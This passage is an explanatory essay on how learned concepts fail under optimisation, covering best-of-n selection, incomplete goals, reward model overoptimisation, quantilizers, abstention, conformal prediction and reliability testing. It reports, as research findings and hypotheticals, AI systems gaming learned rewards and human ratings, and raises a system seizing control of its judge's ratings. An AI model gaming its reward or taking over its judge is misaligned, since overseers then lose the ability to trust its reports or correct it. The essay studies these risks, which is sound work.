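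Accuracy may not be the best sign of whether robust training teaches the right concept. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, cites an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo as a hopeful sign. They altered photographs until robust networks classified them differently, and the same changes altered what people saw. Random changes of equal size had no effect on people. This suggests that the networks' boundaries had moved closer to human ones. However, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a 2026 study of 21 robust networks, argues that a network can resist small changes without sorting images as people do.

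### Choosing the best of many

A search can find a rare error even if it is far from every ordinary case. Suppose a program generates n plans at random and chooses the one that scores highest on a learned concept of "safe plan". A small share e of the plans are unsafe, but the program wrongly includes them in the concept. (They are missed cases of "unsafe plan".) If these plans score higher than all the safe ones, the program chooses an unsafe plan whenever the n plans include at least one. The probability of this is

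1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1/10,000, the risk grows quickly with the number of plans:

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing an unsafe one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

A test on 100 random plans would probably find nothing wrong, but a program that picks the best of 10,000 would choose an unsafe plan more often than not.

The result depends on unsafe plans scoring highest. If they scored no differently from safe ones, the chance would stay at 0.01% however many plans the program compared. Real cases may lie anywhere between these extremes, but selection tends to push them towards the worse one. A plan can score highly because it is good or because it is overrated, so the top-scoring plans will tend to include more overrated ones than a random sample does.

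### Goals that leave something out

Errors of this kind can come from a goal that leaves out something people care about, as well as from small flaws in a learned boundary. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models such a goal. A person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.

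In their example, a company that recommends online content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The company tells its system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and nothing can fall below zero. It could then pass through these stages:

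| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, both the score and the true value rise, so the goal would appear to work well in an early test. After the second stage, the score keeps rising while the true value falls. As the score gains its last 0.14 points, the true value falls by 1.86 points.

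Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the goal will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve something the goal includes, so the final state couldn't have been the best one for the goal.

The loss can be limited, as in the example, where the floor at zero keeps it below 2 points. For the loss to have no limit, two conditions must hold. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for any given level of value, the possible states worth at least that much must form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, a robot that fully optimises any incomplete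 goal will end below any level of value we choose. Without the second condition, a robot could optimise some incomplete goals forever while the true value kept returning to an acceptable level.

The theorem describes the end of the process, so a robot that stops early may do a lot of good. The theorem also assumes that maintaining an omitted attribute always uses resources. If maintaining well-being used no resources, the robot would have no reason to reduce it.

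One remedy is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on a suitable goal is then a real gain, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. Another is to keep revising the goal so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If it can waste resources without limit, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

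### Overoptimising a learned reward

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices to predict which answers they will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when this adjustment goes too far. Human judgments are expensive to collect, so the researchers used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They measured how the gold score changed as they optimised answers to score highly on a separate proxy model.

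"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that too much optimisation against a proxy score eventually lowered the gold score, which stood in for the true objective. This happened both when the researchers picked the best of n answers and when they trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moved the chatbot further from its original behaviour for the same gain or harm, but the relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for both methods.

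Researchers measure the distance from the original behaviour by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to their outputs. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and on its training data. The gain is greatest when log d = α/β − 1 and falls back to zero when log d = α/β. At that point, d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there. If the formula holds that far, a developer who keeps optimising will eventually lose the entire gain.

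Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula described these methods well, with GPT-4 as the judge of true quality. Smaller models tended to rely more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

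*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a newer law that takes account of how much preference data the proxy was trained on. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and held across different model sizes and optimisation methods. All three studies used a model as the standard of quality, so they can't show where that model's judgments differ from what people want.

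Human judges also make errors that optimisation can exploit. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) described research in which training on human feedback improved a model's ratings while its actual performance got worse. She also gave a hypothetical example in which people like a few emojis, and further training leads a chatbot to put them everywhere.

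### The dispute over generated faces

Some researchers see image generators as evidence that learned concepts are more complete than these results suggest. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites AI risk researcher Katja Grace's observation that these programs easily produce realistic human faces. Their faces include nostrils, which a programmer might forget when describing a face by hand. If networks can learn human values equally well, they are less likely to omit something essential, as some earlier writers on AI feared they would.

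Critics reply that producing a typical face is a different task from finding the image with the highest possible face score. A generator draws from the range of faces it has learned, so it seldom produces anything far outside it. A search for the highest score considers every possible image and may return one that no person would recognise as a face. Critics say an AI system does this kind of search when it uses a learned measure of value to choose its plans.

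Supporters of the argument answer that practical systems can limit their search. A program can combine a score with a model of what images normally look like to find a high-scoring image that is also realistic. Critics accept that this works for faces but point out that faces are common in the training data. One critic predicts that a generator trained on everything except faces would produce nightmarish faces if guided by a face score. Good plans for new problems may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case a system that stays close to that data might never find them.

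Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure coverage under different distributions. Grace's argument is about ordinary faces, and there is strong evidence that networks have learned those. The critics are concerned with the cases a search would choose. Nearly complete coverage of ordinary faces is little evidence of coverage of those cases, as the spheres and the best-of-n calculation both show.

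A system may also learn a concept well without optimising for it. Dragan once worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards. She now thinks a language model would infer that the owner wanted to keep the house of cards, but that developers have no reliable way to turn that inference into the goal the system optimises. She considers it promising to ask the model what people want, but she showed an example in which a model reversed its answer to a moral question when the user no longer asked for an explanation.

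The dispute therefore depends partly on whether developers can make learned scores withstand a determined search. In a 2018 exchange quoted in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that no realistic amount of computing power would remove the odd errors that a powerful search could find. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought that larger networks, more data and adversarial training would probably be enough. A later forecast by Bartoldson and colleagues gives some support to both: accuracy on altered photographs should eventually reach the human level, but this would take an enormous amount of computing even for tiny pictures in ten classes. A reader of the essay adds that, to train a robust model, developers need to know which changes an opponent can make and what the right answer is afterwards, and that they may know neither when the concept is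 human values.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Another approach is to limit the search. In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the top fraction q of options instead of choosing the best one. The options come from a base distribution that people already consider fairly safe, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation.

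A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, so it makes any option at most 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. If a share e of the options are wrongly included, the chance of picking one is therefore at most e/q, even if they all score highest. With e = 1/10,000 and q = 1%, this limit is 1%, while choosing the best of 10,000 random options would pick a wrongly included one 63% of the time if they all score highest. The quantilizer's choice scores somewhat lower, ranking on average above 99.5% of the options, while the best of 10,000 typically ranks above 99.99%.

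Choosing the best of only 100 options gives almost the same protection, because the chance of including a bad one is again about 1%. Penalising a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour works similarly, but limiting the KL divergence doesn't set a fixed cap on how much more likely a particular output can become.

A quantilizer can multiply the expected harm of its base distribution by up to 1/q, so it is safe only if that expected harm is low enough to begin with. If one option in 10,000 would cause a loss of 1,000,000, choosing at random has an expected loss of 100, and a quantilizer with q = 1% could raise it to 10,000. The risk also grows with repeated use. After 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful choice is 63%.

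Reducing q gives better results but weakens the protection, and at q = 1/10,000 the guarantee disappears in this example. A quantilizer also performs poorly on tasks where good options are extremely rare. If only one plan in a million would work, a system with q = 1% would find it at most once in 10,000 attempts. To find such plans more often, developers would have to search harder, improve the base distribution or narrow the learned concept to include fewer bad options.

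## Drawing the boundary narrowly, abstaining and asking

Makers who can't foresee every bad case can choose to accept only cases close to ones they have already approved, knowing that the learned region will then miss much of the concept's extent. This suits a concept used as a list of permitted cases, like the forager's list of safe mushrooms.

### The narrowest simple rule

*Conservative concept boundary*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of this idea for AI systems. In his example, someone tells a program that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four rules fit these labels. This table compares them on the numbers from 1 to 100.

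| Rule | Numbers accepted | Coverage if the person meant odd numbers | Wrongly included if the person meant odd primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 100% | 26 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 18% | 2 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 14% | 0 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 8% | 0 |

A program that selects the simplest rule will choose the first rule, which also accepts numbers far larger than any example. The last rule is the narrowest, but it is only a list and accepts nothing new. Yudkowsky wants a rule that is simple and also accepts as few cases as possible, which points to one of the middle two. He doesn't say how much extra complexity a narrower boundary is worth.

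One reader took this to mean an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty for wrongly included cases, perhaps 100 times the penalty for missed ones. That isn't enough in the number example, because "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven labelled numbers, so a heavier penalty would not narrow it. Labelled counterexamples can only rule out errors that somebody thought to include. To get a narrow rule, the makers have to penalise the size of the region it covers.

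### A new burrito that isn't poisonous

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI system that has to make a burrito. Its makers show it five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might accept a burrito containing botulinum toxin, because none of the five counterexamples contained the toxin. The makers could add a burrito with botulinum toxin as a counterexample, but the system might then use ricin, and if they added a counterexample for ricin, it might use radioactive iodine.

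With a narrow rule, the system's designers don't have to think of every poison. They show the system five good burritos, none of which happen to be poisonous, and the rule excludes anything too different from them. The rule must still allow a sixth burrito that isn't a molecule-for-molecule copy of one of the first five.

Yudkowsky argues that the makers should draw this boundary around the causes of the data rather than the data itself. Suppose the system learns from photographs, and a safe burrito and a poisoned one look identical. Even the narrowest boundary around the photographs then accepts both or rejects both. Separating them requires a boundary in a space that describes the burritos themselves, so the system needs a model of what produced each photograph, and that model must include the poison.

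He applies the same idea to plans. A system that plans conservatively would make a burrito the way people usually do, by buying ingredients and cooking them, rather than build one with microscopic machines. If an unusual step seemed much better than the alternatives, the system could flag it for a person to check.

### Could the learner do this by itself?

Paul Christiano (2016) doubted that developers need a special method for narrow concepts. He suggested that the system should consider many possible meanings of "burrito", give each a probability, and make whatever is most likely to be a burrito rather than whatever is most burrito-like.

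In the number example, suppose the program gives a probability of 50% to "all odd numbers", 30% to "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and 20% to "primes from 3 to 19". The number 21 has a 50% chance of belonging to the concept, 9 has an 80% chance, and 7 is certain to belong. A program that picks the number most likely to belong will therefore pick one that fits the narrowest rule, even without being instructed to be cautious.

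Yudkowsky replied that the two approaches might still give different results. If all the good burritos were fresh and the rejected ones stale, the object rated most likely to be a burrito might be fresher than any real one, unless the meanings under consideration included one in which a burrito can be too fresh. The program might also find a strange object that makes people wrongly certain it is a burrito. Averaging over meanings protects only if the right restriction is among the meanings considered.

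In another comment that month, Christiano (2016) separated two tasks. In the first, the system has to extend "burrito" from a few examples as people intend, which he thought hopeless. In the second, "burrito" means whatever an actual judging process would accept if given enough time. A system that can recognise things the judge would definitely accept will earn the most reward by making those, so training alone should make it cautious.

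This depends on having a good judge. Christiano pointed out that if the judge examines only 1% of burritos, it can spend 50 times the resources that went into making each one and still raise the average resources used per burrito by only half. He thought a judge modestly more powerful than the maker would probably be enough, but he wasn't sure, and he called the design of such a judge the biggest open problem in his approach. Yudkowsky asked what would stop the system from seizing control of the judge's ratings, or from using a poison that the judge's builders had never heard of.

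Yudkowsky also raised an objection to his own proposal. Even a simple, narrow region may contain some dangerous cases, and a strong enough search for the best case by some other standard may find them, just as choosing the plan that looks best out of many favours overrated ones. If safety depends on the narrow boundary, the boundary has to exclude those cases too.

He suggests two partial remedies. The first is for people to check unusual steps before the system acts, though they may miss a problem. The second is to define "conservative" so that it excludes any case that is the only one in the region with the special property the search targets. He warns that this definition could become circular, since any event the system plans has the special property of having been planned.

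### The smallest region that holds the examples

Researchers have working methods for parts of this proposal. In one-class classification, a program sees only examples of the concept and looks for the smallest region that holds a set share of them:

minimise the volume of L, subject to L containing at least a share 1 − α of the examples

With α = 5%, the region may leave out one example in 20, so that a few odd or mislabelled ones don't stretch it.

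Which region is smallest, and so which cases look abnormal, depends on the scale the makers choose. Suppose five readings are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 16, and the program has to find the shortest interval that holds four of them. The interval from 1 to 10 is 9 long and the one from 3 to 16 is 13 long, so the program leaves out 16. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count as equal distances, the first interval spans a factor of 10 and the second a factor of about 5.3, so the program leaves out 1.

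### Answering only when confident

A classifier with abstention gives an answer on some cases and passes the rest to a person or a safer procedure. Its acceptance rate is the share of inputs that it answers. (Researchers who study abstention call this "coverage", but it is a different quantity from the share of a concept that a region captures.) The usual design ranks answers by the classifier's confidence and accepts those above a threshold. Moving the threshold traces out a curve of error against acceptance rate, as in this invented example with 1,000 X-rays:

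| Acceptance rate | X-rays answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| 80% | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |

The curve falls only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence had nothing to do with its errors, the error rate would stay near 8% however few X-rays it answered. The last five errors are the ones it made most confidently, so they are the hardest to remove by raising the threshold.

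The best threshold depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a correct answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses K, and abstaining gains nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, answering pays on average when

p − K(1 − p) > 0, or p > K/(K + 1)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the classifier should answer whenever the probability that it is correct is above 50%. If a wrong answer does 1,000 times as much harm, that probability has to be above 99.9%. A classifier can follow this rule only if its stated confidence is accurate, and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes neural networks as notoriously overconfident.

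### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects for inaccurate confidence by checking it against fresh examples. It gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer with a probability that the user chooses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the procedure:

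1. Take a trained classifier and n labelled examples that it has never seen.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Choose an error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, multiply (n + 1) by (1 − α), round up, and call the score at that position q.
4. For a new case, include every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

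Suppose a program identifies mushrooms from photographs, and its scores on nine test photographs are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.85. With α = 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.60, and the set includes every species with a probability of at least 0.40. If the program gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.55 for parasol, 0.42 for death cap and 0.03 for all other species combined, the set contains both parasol and death cap. A forager who eats a mushroom only when every species in its set is edible would not eat this one.

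The proof uses only the order of the scores. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest of the original nine, in which case the set contains the correct species. This guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad one produces large sets that are of little use.

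Angelopoulos and Bates call the guarantee marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases. They note that the basic method does worse than promised on hard groups and better on easy ones. Suppose 95% of mushrooms are easy and 5% are hard, and the set contains the right species for 94% of the easy ones but only 14% of the hard ones. The average is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. If hard species make up half the mushrooms after a wet autumn, the average falls to 54%. The guarantee no longer applies because the new mushrooms don't come from the same source as the test photographs.

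Angelopoulos and Bates describe versions that give the guarantee separately for each known group, and others that adjust for certain shifts in the data. Neither kind helps with a group that nobody has identified. Taylor and colleagues also argue that guaranteeing a set contains the right answer 95% of the time is too weak when a single error could be extremely harmful.

### When unfamiliar cases can't be detected

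If a mushroom's species isn't among the program's labels, no set of those labels will contain the right answer. The program needs to recognise that the mushroom is unlike its training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when a program can learn this from known cases alone. They count detection as learnable if one method, given enough examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest possible error for every combination of known and unknown cases under consideration.

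"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that a program can't, in general, learn to detect unknown cases when they can overlap with known ones. Suppose a known edible species and an unknown poisonous one sometimes produce the same photograph. The program makes the fewest errors by accepting such photographs if the poisonous species is rare, and by rejecting them if it is common. But the training photographs show only the edible species, so they look the same in both situations, and adding more won't reveal which rule is better.

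Detection can also be unlearnable when known and unknown cases don't overlap. The program then has to guess how far the known cases extend beyond its examples. If it guesses too far, it may accept unknown cases, and if it doesn't guess far enough, it will reject known ones. Fang and colleagues prove that no method succeeds in every such situation when the available rules have limited complexity but can accept infinitely many inputs, and at least one rule rejects any given input. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but so large that meeting this condition is of little practical help.

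Some of their results are more encouraging. For example, detection is learnable for images when the unknown ones clearly differ from the known ones in both content and style. But they conclude that no single method will work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar limits for a detector that only has to rank known cases above unknown ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reports that a weaker standard of learning turns several of the negative results into positive ones, but that even this standard sometimes can't be met when known and unknown cases don't overlap.

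These theorems rule out a general method that rejects the unknown cases while still accepting nearly all the known ones. They don't rule out Yudkowsky's proposal, because they concern both kinds of error together, and a program that rejects everything never accepts an unknown case.

### Language models that should abstain

A user might tell a chatbot that a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram for a dog and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The chatbot should ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing details, false premises or no known answer. It measured how often each model declined to give a definite answer when it should have, which is the model's coverage of the concept "questions that need abstention".

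The scores ranged from nearly perfect on a dataset of unknowable facts to almost zero on a dataset of medical questions. Model size had almost no effect, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters scoring about the same. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, although it made answers to answerable questions more accurate. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with people on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may not mean much. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

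The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that models trained to reason step by step internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. This suggests that the failure comes partly from what training rewards.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. If only a correct answer earns a reward, abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, so a guess is always worth making. The obvious remedy is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and some amount c in between for abstaining. A model that maximizes its expected reward will then answer whenever its chance of being right is above c.

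In practice, ordinary training with these rewards often failed. In a maze task where reaching a safe square earned 0.4, the program soon went to the safe square every time and stopped trying to solve the maze. Early in training, an attempt succeeds too rarely to be worth 0.4. Once the program almost never makes one, it has almost no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead trained models to maximise

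(1 − c) log P(correct) + c log(1 − P(wrong))

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a correct answer approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model away from always abstaining.

On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The cautious model therefore got at most 17.8% of the problems right and abstained on at least 73%. At least a third of its answers were wrong, whereas a model that answered only when it was at least 80% likely to be right would get at most a fifth of its answers wrong.

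### Asking which concept the makers meant

Several reasonable concepts may classify an unfamiliar case differently. In a classic machine learning parable, an army trains a network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learns to detect sunshine because all the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist, told Taylor and colleagues about a similar case in his laboratory. A classifier identified insects on microscope slides very accurately by the size of the bubbles, because his team had prepared the slides for each kind of insect on a different day.

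Ambiguity identification means detecting that more than one simple concept fits the data and asking a person which one they meant. An Arbital article explains why asking about borderline cases isn't enough. A program that identifies tanks by brightness might show the user meaningless images of medium brightness. The user would say that none of them are tanks, and the program would then label only very bright images as tanks. These questions would never reveal that brightness was the wrong concept. A better question would use a picture of a tank on a cloudy day.

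The article suggests that a program could generate random examples of the concept it has learned and check whether they differ noticeably from the real ones. If the program had learned to recognize bright pictures instead of tanks, it would generate random bright pictures that look nothing like photographs of tanks. This would show that it had missed something the real examples share.

If the program has a list of possible concepts, it can ask about cases on which they disagree. In the number example, asking about 9 separates the primes from the other two wider rules, and asking about 21 separates those two from each other. At best, each yes-or-no answer halves the list, so 20 questions could pick out one concept from a million.

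A program that can't choose its questions may need many more. Suppose it deals with cases as they arrive, answers when all the remaining concepts agree, and otherwise asks. It will never make a mistake if the right concept is on the list, because it answers only when that concept gives the same answer. Each question removes at least one concept, so a list of a million could require up to 999,999 questions. If the right concept isn't on the list, the remaining concepts may all agree on a wrong answer, and the program will give that answer without asking.

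Taylor and colleagues point out that most research on choosing which questions to ask assumes either that the list of possible concepts is very simple or that new cases resemble the old ones. Neither assumption holds if, for instance, an enemy learns about the detector and starts to disguise its tanks. Commenting on the Arbital article, Christiano argued that a fairly sophisticated system could predict what people would say about an unfamiliar picture, so the harder problem is getting it to ask. The reasoning models that express doubt and then answer anyway are consistent with this view.

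### Extending the concept

A system could also try to work out what the concept should mean in a new situation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, then at the company Aligned AI, describes his research on this. He calls the underlying problem model splintering, in which the features that a goal relied on stop occurring together.

In one of Armstrong's examples, a system learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. It then sees an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it. The original pictures are consistent with a goal about the expression or a goal about the text. Armstrong's method produces several candidate goals when this happens.

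Unlabelled examples help show which candidates matter. If every training picture has either two zeros or two ones, one above the other, a classifier could use the top digit, the bottom digit or any single curve in either. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ, so the top digit and the bottom digit become the useful candidates. If the unlabelled pictures instead mixed the left and right halves of digits, different candidates would matter.

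A person can then choose between the candidates, or the system can look for an outcome that does reasonably well on all of them. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the scores, as a placeholder for a fuller method. A plan that scores 100 on one candidate and 1 on the other gets 4.6 + 0 = 4.6, while a plan that scores 20 on both gets about 6.0, so the system prefers the second plan. Adding the scores directly would favour the first plan, by 101 to 40.

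This fails when the candidates are opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines one candidate under which it is always good for his bank balance to be high, and another under which it is good for the balance to be low after some arbitrary date. After that date, no outcome is good under both. Armstrong would ignore a reversal like this unless something in the person's behaviour suggested it.

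He also thinks extrapolation could help a system distinguish images from their causes. A system rewarded for videos of happy people might fill the world with such videos, which fit its training data perfectly. But he believes "real people being happy" would be among the next simplest explanations of that data for any system with a good model of the world. He hasn't proved this, and says no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or must fail. It can fail when there are too many candidate explanations and a wrong choice would be disastrous.

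### What each response costs

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and recognises 100 of them as unfamiliar. One of those 100 would do serious harm if carried out, and the other 99 would be useful. Checking a request takes a person two minutes. Suppose also that if the assistant extrapolates, its candidate concepts agree on 90 of the unfamiliar requests, and it asks about the other ten.

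| Response | Useful requests refused | Human time per day | How the harmful request could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything unfamiliar | 99 | none | it can't, once recognised as unfamiliar |
| Ask about everything unfamiliar | none, if the person judges well | 3 hours 20 minutes | the person approves it by mistake |
| Extrapolate, and ask if the candidates disagree | few or none | 20 minutes | every candidate wrongly accepts it, or the person does |

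Refusal does little harm if the missed requests are unimportant, but people may stop using an assistant that refuses too often, or switch off its restrictions. Asking allows the useful requests but relies on someone staying alert through 99 harmless ones. A reviewer who catches the harmful request 95% of the time would still let one through about every 20 days. Extrapolation saves most of the reviewer's time by leaving 90 requests unchecked, so it is safe only if the candidates include one that would reject the harmful request.

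All three depend on the assistant recognising that the request is unfamiliar. If there were really 105 unfamiliar requests and the harmful one was among the five the assistant overlooked, it would carry out that request without refusing, asking or comparing any candidates.

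## How much testing a rare, costly gap requires

Some missed cases will get through whether a system refuses, asks or extrapolates. How rare they have to be depends on how often people use the system and how much harm each missed case does. The makers can work out that limit with a short calculation, but showing that the system meets it can take more tests than anyone could run.

### What a gap costs

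The average harm from a gap is

expected harm = N × p × h

where N is the number of uses, p is the chance that any one use is a missed case, and h is the harm that a missed case does. If the makers decide how much harm H they can tolerate, the largest tolerable chance is p = H/(N × h).

Suppose people use an assistant a billion times a day, and its makers will tolerate an average of $10,000 of harm a day. Suppose also that one use in 100,000 is dangerous. Then p is 1/100,000 times the share of dangerous cases that the safety filter misses.

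| Harm per missed case | Tolerable chance per use | Missed cases | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10 a day | 99.9% |
| $100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 every 10 days | 99.999% |
| $10 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 every 1,000 days | 99.99999% |

If some cases do more harm than others, the formula needs stakes-weighted coverage, which counts each case by its cost:

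expected harm = N × P(x ∈ C) × E[c(x) | x ∈ C] × (1 − stakes-weighted coverage)

The first three factors together give the harm that would result if the filter missed everything.

All three rows of the table have the same average harm, but a company that could easily pay $10,000 a day might not survive a single loss of $10 million. If the harm is irreversible, the makers may prefer to limit the chance that it ever happens. If p is the chance of a missed case in one use, the chance of at least one in N uses is about N × p when that product is small. Keeping this chance below 1% over ten years of this assistant's use would require p to be below about 3 in 10¹⁵.

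### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

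p ≈ 3/n

If a system's true failure rate were higher than 3/n, it would get through n tests without a failure less than 5% of the time. So n tests without a failure put an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, for example, the limit is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 tests aren't enough to show that.

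Higher confidence requires fairly little extra testing. With no failures in n tests, the limit is 4.6/n for 99% confidence and 6.9/n for 99.9%. Failures also raise the limit. At 95% confidence, it is 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two.

The best-known use of this reasoning is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. Injuries are much more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles in 2013, so a comparable claim about injuries would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles.

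Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. Suppose they are 20% safer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 54 people on average and the cars about 44. A count of 44 typically varies by about its square root, 6.6, so the difference is barely large enough for 95% confidence. The robotaxi company Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). At that pace, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years, and 5 billion would take 48 years.

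Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Waiting for the evidence also has a drawback. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that under a less demanding standard, the technology might become as good as the average driver sooner and save more lives overall. But a crash by a car that wasn't ready could provoke enough public anger to stop the industry.

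For the assistant with a billion uses a day, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 million would take 300 million tests without a failure, or about seven hours of use. Showing a rate below one in a trillion would take 3 trillion, or more than eight years of use. To show that a system will average less than one failure in some period, testers need three such periods of use without a failure. An evaluation of 1,000 questions without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which would allow up to three million failures a day.

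Testers can save most of this effort if they can collect dangerous cases directly. In the assistant's first row, the filter is allowed to miss one dangerous case in 1,000, and testing it on 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss is enough to show that it meets this limit. The last row would still need 30 million. The saving depends on knowing how common dangerous cases are and on collecting ones that resemble those in real use.

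### When the limit no longer applies

The rule of three doesn't cover a system that has changed or cases from a different source. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Derek Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the driving estimate assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. The tests also have to be independent, so a thousand rewordings of one request count as closer to one test than to a thousand.

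A limit on the overall failure rate may no longer hold if the mix of cases changes. Suppose a detector passes 3,000 tests, 30 of which come from a rare group. Its overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but with only 30 tests from the rare group, the failure rate within that group could still be as high as about 10%. If the group grows from 1% of uses to half of them, the overall rate could reach 5%, which is 50 times the original limit.

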